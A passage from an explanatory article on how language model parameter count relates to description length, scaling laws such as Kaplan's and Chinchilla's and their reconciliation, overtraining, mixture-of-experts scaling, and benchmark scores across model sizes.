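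Quantization is a limited way to measure description length because it stores at least 1 bit per parameter, so the measured size always grows in proportion to the parameter count. Quantization would assign at least 1 GB to the untrained 8-billion-parameter network, even though a few kilobytes are enough to describe it.

### Information per parameter as models grow

Description length can also help show whether a model's performance will carry over to new text. Only a limited number of models have descriptions of up to $L$ bits, so if the amount of training data is large compared with $L$, it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by luck. Researchers can use this to derive a generalization bound, which guarantees that the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most a certain amount.

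Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived such a bound for language models. It depends mainly on the number of bits in the model's description per training token:

$$\frac{L}{D} \approx \frac{N}{D} \times b,$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per parameter after quantization. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of training computation. With 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they estimate that the loss on new text can exceed the training loss by at most about 2.6 bits per token. The training loss itself is around 2.9 bits, so this is a loose guarantee. But it isn't empty, since guessing at random would cost 15.6 bits per token.

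The researchers tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose it because its training data and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the models' parameters to 4 bits, leaving out the largest model because it did not quantize properly. Although bits per token stayed constant by design, the bound became tighter as the models grew, mainly because the loss varied less from token to token in larger models.

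They then used the area under the loss curve to estimate how much information each model had absorbed. It grew as about

$$6 \times 10^5 \times N^{0.5}$$

bits, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. A model with 100 times as many parameters would contain only about 10 times as much information. By this formula, the estimate is about 19 bits per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6 bits for one with 10 billion. For the models tested, it was higher than the 4 bits per parameter of the quantized file, so the file remained the better bound. The curves cross somewhere between 20 billion and 30 billion parameters, beyond the largest Pythia model. The evidence for falling information per parameter was therefore the trend, and it relied on the same rough subtraction as before.

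### A shorter code for the same model

Qiu and colleagues avoid the subtraction with a method they call requential coding. Prequential coding wastes bits because it reproduces the exact training text, when any other text of the same kind would have taught the model much the same things. In their method, a second model, the teacher, trains on the real data. The model to be described, the student, learns as follows:

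1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches, using random numbers from a known seed.
2. The teacher's probabilities determine which batch on the list to use, in such a way that the result is a fair sample of the teacher's own output.
3. The code records the number of that batch, and the student trains on it.

The receiver has the same student and seed, so it can generate the chosen batch from its number, without the teacher. Each step takes about as many bits as the difference between the two models' predictions. If the predictions are identical, the first batch on the list works and the step takes almost no bits.

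For models with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data, the new code used less than 4 bits per parameter. The ordinary prequential code was longer than the weights file, which stores 32 bits per parameter. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the new code used close to 1 bit per parameter, and this figure fell as models grew, except among the smallest models. That is less than the 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter found in experiments on storage capacity.

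Qiu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at the same loss. The larger models had shorter codes, even as the parameter count increased by two orders of magnitude. Similarly, when they averaged the predictions of up to eight models, the group needed fewer bits than a single model with the same loss, despite having more parameters in total. As any one model trained on natural text, however, its code always got longer as its loss fell.

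The number of bits a model contains also depends on its training data. The researchers trained models on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repetitive strings, images and text. The code was very short for both kinds of string, longer for images and longest for text. Quantization would have given about the same size in every case.

One limit of the method is that it describes a student that imitates the teacher, rather than the teacher itself. Sending a model this way would also usually take far too long, because the search for the right batch becomes exponentially slower as the two models differ more. The researchers therefore calculate the length of the code without producing it. The code also includes bits for things the student learned early and later forgot, so a shorter description may exist. Decoding a larger model takes more computation, which the researchers say partly explains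 its shorter code. They think small models might also compress further with more computation.

### Better reasoning from 13 parameters

Another way to study the link between bits and skill is to start with a trained model and see how small a change can improve it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters. They left all of its original parameters fixed and changed each weight matrix $W$ according to

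$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and pick out the two directions in which $W$ acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and only the numbers $v_i$ are trained. Many weight matrices share the same $v_i$, so a few numbers can adjust the whole network. The best-known run used 13 numbers of 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

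The model was trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 maths word problems. It made four attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that ended in the right answer. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, and to 95% with 120. Training the same numbers of parameters to imitate written solutions raised accuracy to only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120.

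Morris and colleagues explain this difference in terms of information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, or at most 90,000 bits over three passes through the problems, and all of that information is relevant to getting the answer right. A written solution contains many more bits, but most of them encode details of wording, which the model must also fit.

The starting score is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure taken from earlier work, and 91.8% after training 13 parameters on a harder set of problems. By those figures, the gain is under 4 points instead of 15. The gain is clearer on harder tests. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 64.6% to 74.6%. The average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters trained and to 53.2% with 196, compared with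 55.2% with all 7.6 billion.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have contained the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training. In either case, these 208 bits would have drawn out existing skill rather than taught the model to reason with almost no added description. Meta's Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed smaller changes to get close to their best scores, as we would expect if they had more skill to draw out. All the tests were in mathematics, so other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

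The experiment therefore limits only the difference between two models. The skill itself may take up any part of the original 15 GB. Still, two models with almost the same description can have quite different scores. A gain like this would not be possible on facts the model had never seen, because 208 bits can hold only about 23 founding years at 9 bits each.

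## What do scaling laws say about parameter count?

The parameter count of a model is a poor measure of its description length, but could still be a good predictor of its loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters, training tokens, or the amount of computation. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to predict the losses of models too expensive to train more than once. The constants in the formula depend on the data and the training method, and two well-known attempts to measure them led to conflicting advice about how large a model should be.

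### A power law in parameters

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table. When a model had plenty of data and trained until it had almost stopped improving, its loss was close to

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. This is a power law, so multiplying $N$ by some factor always has the same proportional effect. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times as many parameters cut it by about 16%. The shape of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

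The law holds only if the model has enough training data. When the amount of data was fixed, adding parameters brought diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty.

They also asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, so a developer who doubles the model has to halve the data. They estimated that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data as computation to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as many tokens.

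According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), this advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The largest dense model as of early 2022 had 530 billion parameters and was trained on even fewer tokens, 270 billion.

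### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of computation.
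2. They fixed nine budgets of computation and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the losses for one budget form a valley, and the best size is at the bottom.
3. They fitted a single formula to the losses of all the models.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with training computation. Size grew as computation to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Parameters and training data should therefore grow about equally, so ten times the computation calls for roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

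DeepMind already had a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher, trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the new estimates, the best model for the same computation would have only 40 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did worse than Gopher in only four subjects. It also recalled more facts, correctly answering 31.5% of the real search queries in Natural Questions without looking anything up, compared with 24.5% for Gopher.

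The smaller model had a quarter of the parameters but did better on both exam questions and recall, because it was trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable training runs at large scale. They also warned that a larger training set is more likely to contain some of the test material, although they were less concerned about this for MMLU than for tests of raw text prediction.

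### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so a run cut short would not have reached the low learning rates that bring the loss down.

Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing one part of the method at a time, using over 900 training runs. The ranges below cover two datasets.

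| Change to the method | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's method) | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88, then got 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step.

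The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by around 10% for the larger models in these experiments, but by around 90% for the smallest. During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up took about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best total training length for the smallest models. The extra tokens used on those models made the best amount of data seem to grow slowly with computation and the best model size seem to grow fast.

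Gradually lowering the learning rate to suit each run changed the exponent by only about 0.03. In the last step, the researchers didn't lower the rate at all and still got Chinchilla's exponent, so the original explanation was wrong.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of the disagreement to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, which left out the embedding table. The table is a negligible share of a large model, but it makes up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, left out the embedding parameters and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and, from those same models, found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

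Chinchilla's own parameter counts were also ambiguous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated them from the published designs in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* and got figures up to 15.2% different from those reported. The recommended ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter with either set of counts. Multiplying every count by the same number would not change how the ratio varies with computation, but adding the same number to every count would, because it affects small models more. Leaving out embeddings is an error of the second kind.

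### The formula and its terms

Hoffmann's third method used the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of training can remove because the next word is never completely predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The loss is calculated with natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 equals 1.44 bits per token.

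Increasing $N$ by 1% lowers the loss by about 1% of $\alpha A/N^\alpha$, and increasing $D$ by 1% lowers it by about 1% of $\beta B/D^\beta$. Either change raises the computation by 1%. At the best split between parameters and data, these two reductions must be equal, since otherwise the developer could lower the loss by moving computation from one to the other.

The published constants fail this test for Chinchilla, giving 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for data. By its developers' formula, Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained for longer. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that the formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter at this scale, while the other two methods recommend about 20.

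To find out why, they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. They found two problems with the original constants. The original paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also explained the paper's implausibly narrow margin of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

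The refitted constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. With these, the two gains for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.027, so it was almost exactly the right size for the computation used to train it.

### A small model against a large one

The formula allows a comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher with a model like Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

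| Constants | Model | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 280 billion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Published | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |
| Refitted | 280 billion, 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Refitted | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
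| Refitted | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

With the published constants, the 8-billion-parameter model should do almost as well as the 70-billion-parameter model, because its extra data make up for nearly all the parameters it lacks. It should also easily beat the model 35 times its size. With the refitted constants, it comes last of the three. Its predicted loss is now 0.05 higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's, up from 0.01, so it gives the right token about 5% less probability on average. Undoing the rounding of the original constants would by itself widen the gap to 0.02.

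The two sets of constants have nearly the same size terms, but the data term is much smaller in the refitted set, so training on more text does less to help a small model catch up with a larger one. Under the published constants, the 8-billion-parameter model would match the 70-billion one after about 26 trillion tokens. Under the refitted constants it never would, because even with unlimited data its loss would be 1.99, still above the larger model's. To match Chinchilla, a model would need at least 3 billion parameters by the published constants and 11 billion by the refitted ones.

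For a given way of building and training models, the scaling-law formula implies a minimum parameter count for each level of loss. This is a limited form of the claim that capability needs a longer description. The formula does not guarantee that the same minimum holds for other designs or better data, and researchers have not observed the minimum directly.

Parameter count alone predicts loss under two conditions. If all the models were trained on the same data, the data term is constant and the larger model has the lower loss. If data grow with parameters, both terms shrink together, so the larger model again has the lower loss. When developers choose the two separately, the larger model may have the higher loss, as Gopher did with either set of constants. Someone who knows only that one model has 280 billion parameters and another has 70 billion therefore cannot tell which has the lower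 loss.

Even with both numbers, the comparison between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters is less certain than two decimal places suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues collected nearly all their data at ratios below about 100 tokens per parameter, but the 8-billion-parameter model has a ratio of 1,875. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on models outside the range used to fit it. For models trained on more data than those in the fit, its predictions were off by an average of 1.4% in one set of experiments and 2.0% in another. For models that were also larger, the average errors were 5.2% and 2.5%. The gap of 0.05 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models is only about 2.4% of the loss.

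Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, think the problem is that the formula simply adds the two terms, as if the benefit of more data were the same for a small model as for a large one. In their experiments, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They propose

$$L(N, D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E,$$

which is Chinchilla's formula if $k = 1$. The additional constant cut the 5.2% error to 0.7% but reduced the 2.5% error only slightly. It also changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and at the scale of the largest current training runs, the two formulas disagree by a factor of about 100.

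Other work also found that such extrapolation is fragile. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), formulas fitted only to models with compute-optimal ratios of tokens to parameters did poorly at other ratios, where Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss and Kaplan's explained 50%. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that, outside a narrow range of compute, two formulas fitted to the same runs can imply quite different best model sizes.

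### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla's ratio minimises the computation needed for training, but a popular model uses far more computation afterwards to answer its users. Processing one token takes about $2N$ operations, so a smaller model is cheaper to run, and it also fits on cheaper hardware.

In the example above, training the 8-billion-parameter model takes 22% more operations than training the 70-billion one, but using it takes 16 billion operations per token instead of 140 billion. The savings offset the extra training after about a trillion tokens. If the two models really were almost equally good, as the published constants suggest, any developer who expected to process more tokens than that should choose the smaller one.

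Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the best trade-off between model size and training data for a given amount of use. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use, can save 17% of total computation by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web summary of the replication, points out that these calculations used the badly fitted constants. The exact savings are therefore doubtful, but heavy expected use still favors a smaller model, because it takes less computation to run.

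Developers have gone much further than these examples. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) includes a survey of 257 models with published parameter and training token counts. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 billion to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion. Even the last figure is ten times Chinchilla's ratio. The incentive to train small models on more data is stronger when a model makes many attempts at each question, because each attempt takes more compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) concludes that developers who plan for repeated attempts should train smaller models for longer.

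The ratio probably falls with size partly because the supply of text is limited. At 1,875 tokens per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 131 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that even at the compute-optimal ratio, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion.

### Limits of long training

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to see whether small models stop improving. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the most they tried, and the larger ones up to as many as 1,000. They concluded that there was no sign of a critical size below which a model can't match a larger one. But the loss could still have been falling toward a minimum that these runs didn't reach. Each further reduction in loss also took exponentially more tokens, and formulas fitted only to runs of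 ordinary length overestimated the benefit of extra data.

Pretraining a model to a lower loss may also make it worse after fine-tuning. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was 2–3% worse on several benchmarks, about level with a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

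Springer and colleagues suggest that long training makes a model's parameters more sensitive, so the same change destroys more of what it has learned. In models with 15 million to 90 million parameters, random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had trained. The OLMo versions came from different points in a single run, so their learning rates differed, and researchers later attributed a similar effect in quantization to such differences. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in the small models by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and the effect remained.

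The damage did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 2,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the damage begins. Llama-3-8B's ratio is much closer to OLMo-1B's.

A developer may reuse a heavily trained model by training it on more text or adding layers to it. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that the longer the original training, the smaller the gains from doing this. The gains shrink more when layers are added, and with enough new data, training a new model from scratch gives a better result.

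### Mixture-of-experts models

The laws so far use a single $N$, but a mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an active parameter count, and either could serve as $N$. Hoffmann and colleagues cite early work by Clark and others (2022), who found that adding experts helped less as models grew. Clark and others trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so their results may understate the benefit of extra experts.

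*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports a fit in which total parameters matter most. The loss is proportional to

$$N_{\text{total}}^{-0.052} \; s^{0.018} \; n_{\text{exp}}^{0.005},$$

where $n_{\text{exp}}$ is the number of experts and $s$ is the sparsity, which rises as the router picks a smaller share of them. Suppose a developer doubles the size of every part of the model, so that total and active parameters both double. The formula gives a loss 3.5% lower. If the developer instead doubles the number of experts and the router still picks as many as before, total parameters roughly double, active parameters stay the same, and the loss falls by 2%. Parameters that sit idle for most tokens thus bring more than half the benefit of parameters that are always in use, at almost no extra computation per token.

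A.X K2 grew in the second way, from 192 experts per layer to 256. If the formula holds at that scale, the change lowered its loss by just under 1%.

Total parameters and sparsity together explain 98.3% of the variation in loss, compared with 94.4% for active parameters and sparsity. Using both parameter counts and their interaction explains 98.8%, but the two counts are so strongly correlated that their separate contributions are hard to estimate. Models with about the same total parameter count still have quite different losses.

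*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that when total parameters are held constant, loss first falls as the share of active parameters increases, then slowly rises again. The researchers increased the active share by making each expert larger, so they had to use fewer of them to keep the total constant. Beyond some point, having fewer experts to choose from hurt the model more than their larger size helped. The rise in loss therefore doesn't mean that using more parameters per token is harmful in itself.

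Theory emphasizes the active parameter count instead. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a three-part bound on a model's error. The first part shrinks as active parameters increase, and the second grows with active parameters but shrinks with more data. The third comes from learning which experts to pick, and it rises only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Total parameters affect the bound only through this third part. Because the bound is an upper limit on the error, it is compatible with experiments in which more experts reduce the loss. It also assumes that the data has a simple underlying structure, which a list of unrelated facts lacks.

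*Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that the best division of computation between experts and attention depends on total computation and sparsity. Two models with the same total and active parameter counts could therefore differ in loss because one divides its computation less well.

Chinchilla's ratio is also ambiguous for these models. Kimi K2's developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is 484 tokens for each of its 32 billion active parameters, which is far past the compute-optimal point, but fewer than 16 for each of its trillion total parameters, which is short of it.

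## Do larger models of the same date score higher?

Whether larger models score higher on benchmarks depends on which models one compares. The closest thing to a test of size is a comparison between different sizes of one developer's model, built in much the same way from much the same data. Models from different developers at the same date also differ in data, design and training. When the dates differ too, the newer model usually benefits from what developers have learned since the older one. Most well-known cases of a small model beating a huge one involve models of different dates.

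### Sizes within one family

The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published unusually full records for its six K2-Horizon models. The table gives scores from *K2-Horizon*, all measured with the same test program before the final post-training. The computation column gives the usual estimate for the main training run, based on active parameters.

| Parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Computation (10²³ operations) | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | MBPP |
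|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | all | 5.0 | 0.27 | 44.4 | 27.8 | 12.3 | 53.2 |
| 3.7 | all | 21.9 | 5.0 | 80.7 | 73.3 | 88.2 | 86.4 |
| 7 | all | 21.9 | 9.1 | 83.3 | 73.9 | 87.6 | 91.0 |
| 32 | all | 21.9 | 42 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 36 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 6.1 | 86.9 | 81.3 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| 375 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 21 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

MMLU is the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, AIME contains competition maths problems for school students, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

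Larger models mostly score higher, but not because of size alone. The 0.9-billion-parameter model has about a quarter of the parameters of the next one up, and its developers used a nineteenth as much computation to train it. The 7-billion and 32-billion models are a fairer comparison because they trained on exactly the same batches of text, though the larger one still used 4.6 times as much training computation. The larger one scores 4.8 points higher on MMLU and 9.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond, but only 0.2 points higher on MBPP.

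The 7-billion model would have needed about 100 trillion tokens to match that computation. By Chinchilla's formula, the extra text would close about a third of the gap in loss between the two models with the published constants, and about a sixth with the refitted ones. Most of the gap would then be due to size. This estimate is rough, because even without the extra text the 7-billion model had over 3,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the models used to fit the formula.

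The mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters allows a better test because it was trained on the same batches as the 3.7-billion model, in the same order, with only about 24% more computation. It differs mainly in having ten times as many total parameters, most of them unused for any given token. It scored higher than the 3.7-billion model by 6.2 points on MMLU, 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 3.9 points on AIME. It also came within 2.5 points of the 32-billion dense model on all four tests, with a seventh of the computation. In this family, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters or computation did. A new attention design, which the developers used only in the 36-billion model, may explain some of its advantage.

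Even when models of different sizes train on the same data, the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the best data depend on the model's size. The developers compared three mixtures of training text and found that the best one for models with 1.5 billion parameters would probably be the worst at 32 billion. Maths and instruction-style data helped small models quickly, while ordinary web text helped large models more than small ones. The developers chose the mixture for the larger scale, so the small models may have done slightly worse than they could have. At 32 billion parameters, the predicted difference between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points.

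Easy tests can hide the effect of size. On GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, every K2-Horizon model from 3.7 billion parameters up scored between 92% and 96%. The finished models were much further apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on long command-line tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.6%, the 32-billion model 62.6% and the largest 70.2%. However, these models had different post-training, and the developers tested the smallest under different conditions. On another agent test, a simulated banking job, the 7-billion model scored slightly higher than the 32-billion model, at 25.8% against 24.1%.

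The Inkling family is a clearer exception. Thinking Machines released Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026 and Inkling Small, with 276 billion, two weeks later. They scored 41 and 40 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (*Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling*, 2026).

| Test | Inkling Small (276 billion) | Inkling (975 billion) |
|---|---|---|
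| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32% | 30% |
| GPQA Diamond | 89% | 87% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 55% | 55% |
| Simulated banking job | 15% | 24% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall), accuracy | 31% | 40% |

The smaller model matched or beat the larger one on reasoning and programming, but did much worse on factual recall. Artificial Analysis considers lower factual accuracy typical of models with fewer total parameters. The gap would also fit the idea that facts need more storage than skills do. Nobody outside the lab can tell how much of the smaller model's strength came from better training without seeing both models' training records.

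### Different developers at one date

Index scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis revises the tests as models improve. For version 4.1 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to agent tasks. Version 5.0 followed in the autumn. Raschka (2026) describes it as having nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Factual recall accuracy makes up only 10% of the total, so the index mainly measures skills.

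Comparing scores from different versions of the index can make a larger model look less capable than a smaller one. *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reported in September that MiniCPM5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, scored 23 on the index, ahead of a Google model six times its size. In December, Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a sibling about seven times as large, scored 11. The two scores appear to come from different versions, because otherwise the 2-billion-parameter model would hold the record that Artificial Analysis gave to its sibling.

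The largest K2-Horizon model's score shifted from 31 on an earlier version (Artificial Analysis, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*) to 18 on version 5.0.1 (Artificial Analysis, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*). The 36-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 14 in December, which fits the newer scale. The change from 5.0 to 5.0.1 seems to have had little effect on scores, since Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on both.

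The table therefore combines the December scores of three small models with version 5.0.1 scores for twelve others.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 | 50 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 16 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 | 17 | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,000 | 42 | 30 |
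| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 | 25 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,100 | 52 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 | 23 | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | 501 | 23 | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 | 12 | 14 |
| K2-Horizon MoVA 36B | 36 | 4.7 | 14 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 | 2.8 | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30 | 30 | 6 |

Across the whole range of sizes, larger models tend to score higher. The correlation between the 15 models' ranking by total parameters and their ranking by score is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. For active parameters, it is only about 0.5. These figures are only a rough guide because the models are mostly prominent ones, not a random sample.

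Over a narrower range, parameter count barely predicts score. Eight of the models have between 500 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, and total size and score are almost uncorrelated among them. Mistral Large 4 is the largest of the eight and has the second-lowest score. Among the small models, Qwen3.8 27B scored 20 and Muse Glimmer 30B scored 6, though both are dense and about the same size. A buyer could reasonably expect a model with a trillion parameters to beat one with 15 billion, but could infer little from a twofold difference in size.

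The order also depends on the test. The K2-Horizon developers gave models 200 mathematics preprints containing 717 known errors, most of which the papers' authors had later corrected. GLM-5.3 found 51.5% of the errors, and Kimi K3, which is almost four times larger, found 48.8%. MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, with about a trillion parameters, found 36.8%, only slightly more than K2-Horizon 375B, which found 35.7%. The smaller version of GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, found 30.7%. So the larger model did better within the GLM family, but differences between developers outweighed size for the two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

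*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different dates on a common scale. In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, scored 323. Anthropic does not publish Fable 5.2's size, so its lead is not evidence for or against larger models scoring higher. Fable 5.2 could be larger, better trained or both.

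### Does size matter beyond loss?

More parameters might raise scores only by lowering the loss. If so, a small model trained long enough to reach a large model's loss would be just as capable. But a large model might also gain something from its size that the loss doesn't measure.

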